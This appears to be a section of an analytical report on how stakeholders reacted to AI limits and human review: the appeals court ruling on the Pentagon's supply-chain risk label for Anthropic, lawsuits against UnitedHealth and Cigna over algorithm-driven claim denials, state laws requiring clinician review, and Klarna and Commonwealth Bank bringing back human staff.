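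The appeals court's majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but ruled that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It also deferred to the government on how to weigh the dangers, saying that the president and the secretary must balance "the competing risks" (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling therefore shows that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable enough to satisfy this law, but not that Claude would have failed.

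Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. If she is right about the consequences, the ruling could make a published limit a stronger signal, since keeping one is now riskier, but it would probably also make such limits rarer.

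On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

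### Insurers and the doctors who sign denials

American health insurers commonly tell their members that medical staff decide whether treatment is necessary. In lawsuits against two of the largest, patients say the companies mostly did not follow this limit in practice.

Families of elderly patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the insurer stopped paying for nursing homes too early, using an algorithm called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. If so, staff had little power to disagree with it. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff plan care, and that doctors make coverage decisions under the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

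The families also claim that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that over 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. The 90% figure can't be the error rate for all 10,000, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Many patients were also too ill to appeal, so the lack of an appeal doesn't show that a denial was right.

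ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx had flagged claims in which the diagnosis didn't match a list of approved tests and treatments, and doctors then signed the denials in batches.

Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting software and not AI, that it covers common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. This is partly persuasive, because a doctor may have little to add if a rule is clear and the software applies it correctly. But the patient can still receive a bill, and a doctor who never opens the file can't notice when the rule doesn't fit the case.

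Judges let parts of both lawsuits proceed in early 2025, without deciding whether the denials were wrong. The surviving claims in the UnitedHealth case concern breach of contract, because the insurance documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge in the Cigna case considered whether a denial by an algorithm could count as the decision that the plan required from a medical director. An insurer that promises human review in its contract may therefore have to prove that the review happened, which makes the promise harder to fake than one on a website.

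Several states have responded with laws. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or other qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

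Requiring a doctor to decide might not have stopped what ProPublica described, because doctors did sign Cigna's denials. Arizona's wording addresses the problem more directly, although a regulator would still need records of how doctors reached their decisions. State laws also have limited reach, because federal law sets most of the rules for the private Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case and shields many large employers' health plans from state insurance regulation.

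The lawsuits show that some patients felt wronged, but not how much their trust fell or how much software contributed. Americans complained about being denied coverage long before insurers used algorithms. A patient who loses nursing home coverage may be just as angry if a doctor spent an hour on the decision.

### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, removed people from much of its customer service and later brought some back. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Klarna, customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

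In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna added an option to reach a person, much like the "human from the start" that job seekers valued in the hiring experiment, but did not put a person in charge of every decision. It kept the AI assistant and said later in 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents, though news reports often treated the change as a failure of AI. Most of the enquiries were about payments and refunds, so few would count as high-stakes.

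Klarna's evidence on customers is weak and partly contradictory. The satisfaction figure covers only the first month, and Klarna reported it while advertising its use of AI. Siemiatkowski gave no comparable figures when he later commented on quality. The chats may have become worse over time, or the average may have hidden a few difficult cases that the assistant handled badly. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to reassure people about its service. It didn't publish data showing whether customers trusted it more after it brought back human agents.

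Employees had more influence at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In 2025, the bank cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, which it said had reduced the number of calls staff had to take. The employees' union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and managers were asking staff to work overtime. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. Because the reversal corrected a mistake about workload, it is little evidence of whether customers wanted a person on the phone.

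### Which reactions anyone measured

The cases provide much better evidence about some stakeholders than others.

| Stakeholder | Reaction | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers of AI apps | Downloads of Claude doubled in two days, and many more people than usual deleted ChatGPT | Estimated by app-data firms, but the cause is uncertain |
| The Pentagon, as a buyer | Excluded Anthropic | Official documents and court rulings, which disagree about the motive |
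| Anthropic's business customers | Over 100 expressed fear or doubt, and some switched | Anthropic's account in court, which the government did not dispute |
| Investors in Anthropic | Shares rose 17% on the first day, then fell | Exact prices, with no way to isolate the effect of the limits |
| Technology employees | Hundreds signed letters supporting limits | A count of signatures, not a survey |
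| Patients | Sued UnitedHealth and Cigna | Allegations that no court has yet confirmed in the rulings described here |
| State lawmakers | Required clinicians to make or review denials | The laws themselves |
| Klarna's customers | Equally satisfied at first, then worse served | One company figure, then an executive's remark |
| Commonwealth Bank's employees | Challenged the job cuts through their union | Public statements by the union and the bank |

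The best-measured reaction came from chatbot users, who had the least at stake. They can delete ChatGPT and install Claude in a minute, and analytics firms count those changes. An elderly patient in a nursing home can't easily change insurer in the middle of treatment, so she may keep relying on a company she no longer trusts, and her loss of trust won't show up in download data.

The Pentagon's reaction shows that clear limits do not always win stakeholders' trust. Anthropic stated its limits plainly and kept them despite considerable losses, and the Pentagon, a major customer, trusted it less as a result. The cases do not show whether limits raise trust on average, because nobody asked the same people how much they trusted a company before and after it kept or dropped a limit.

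The insurers' cases could still show whether human review works, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, including how long its doctors spent on each file and how often they disagreed with the software.
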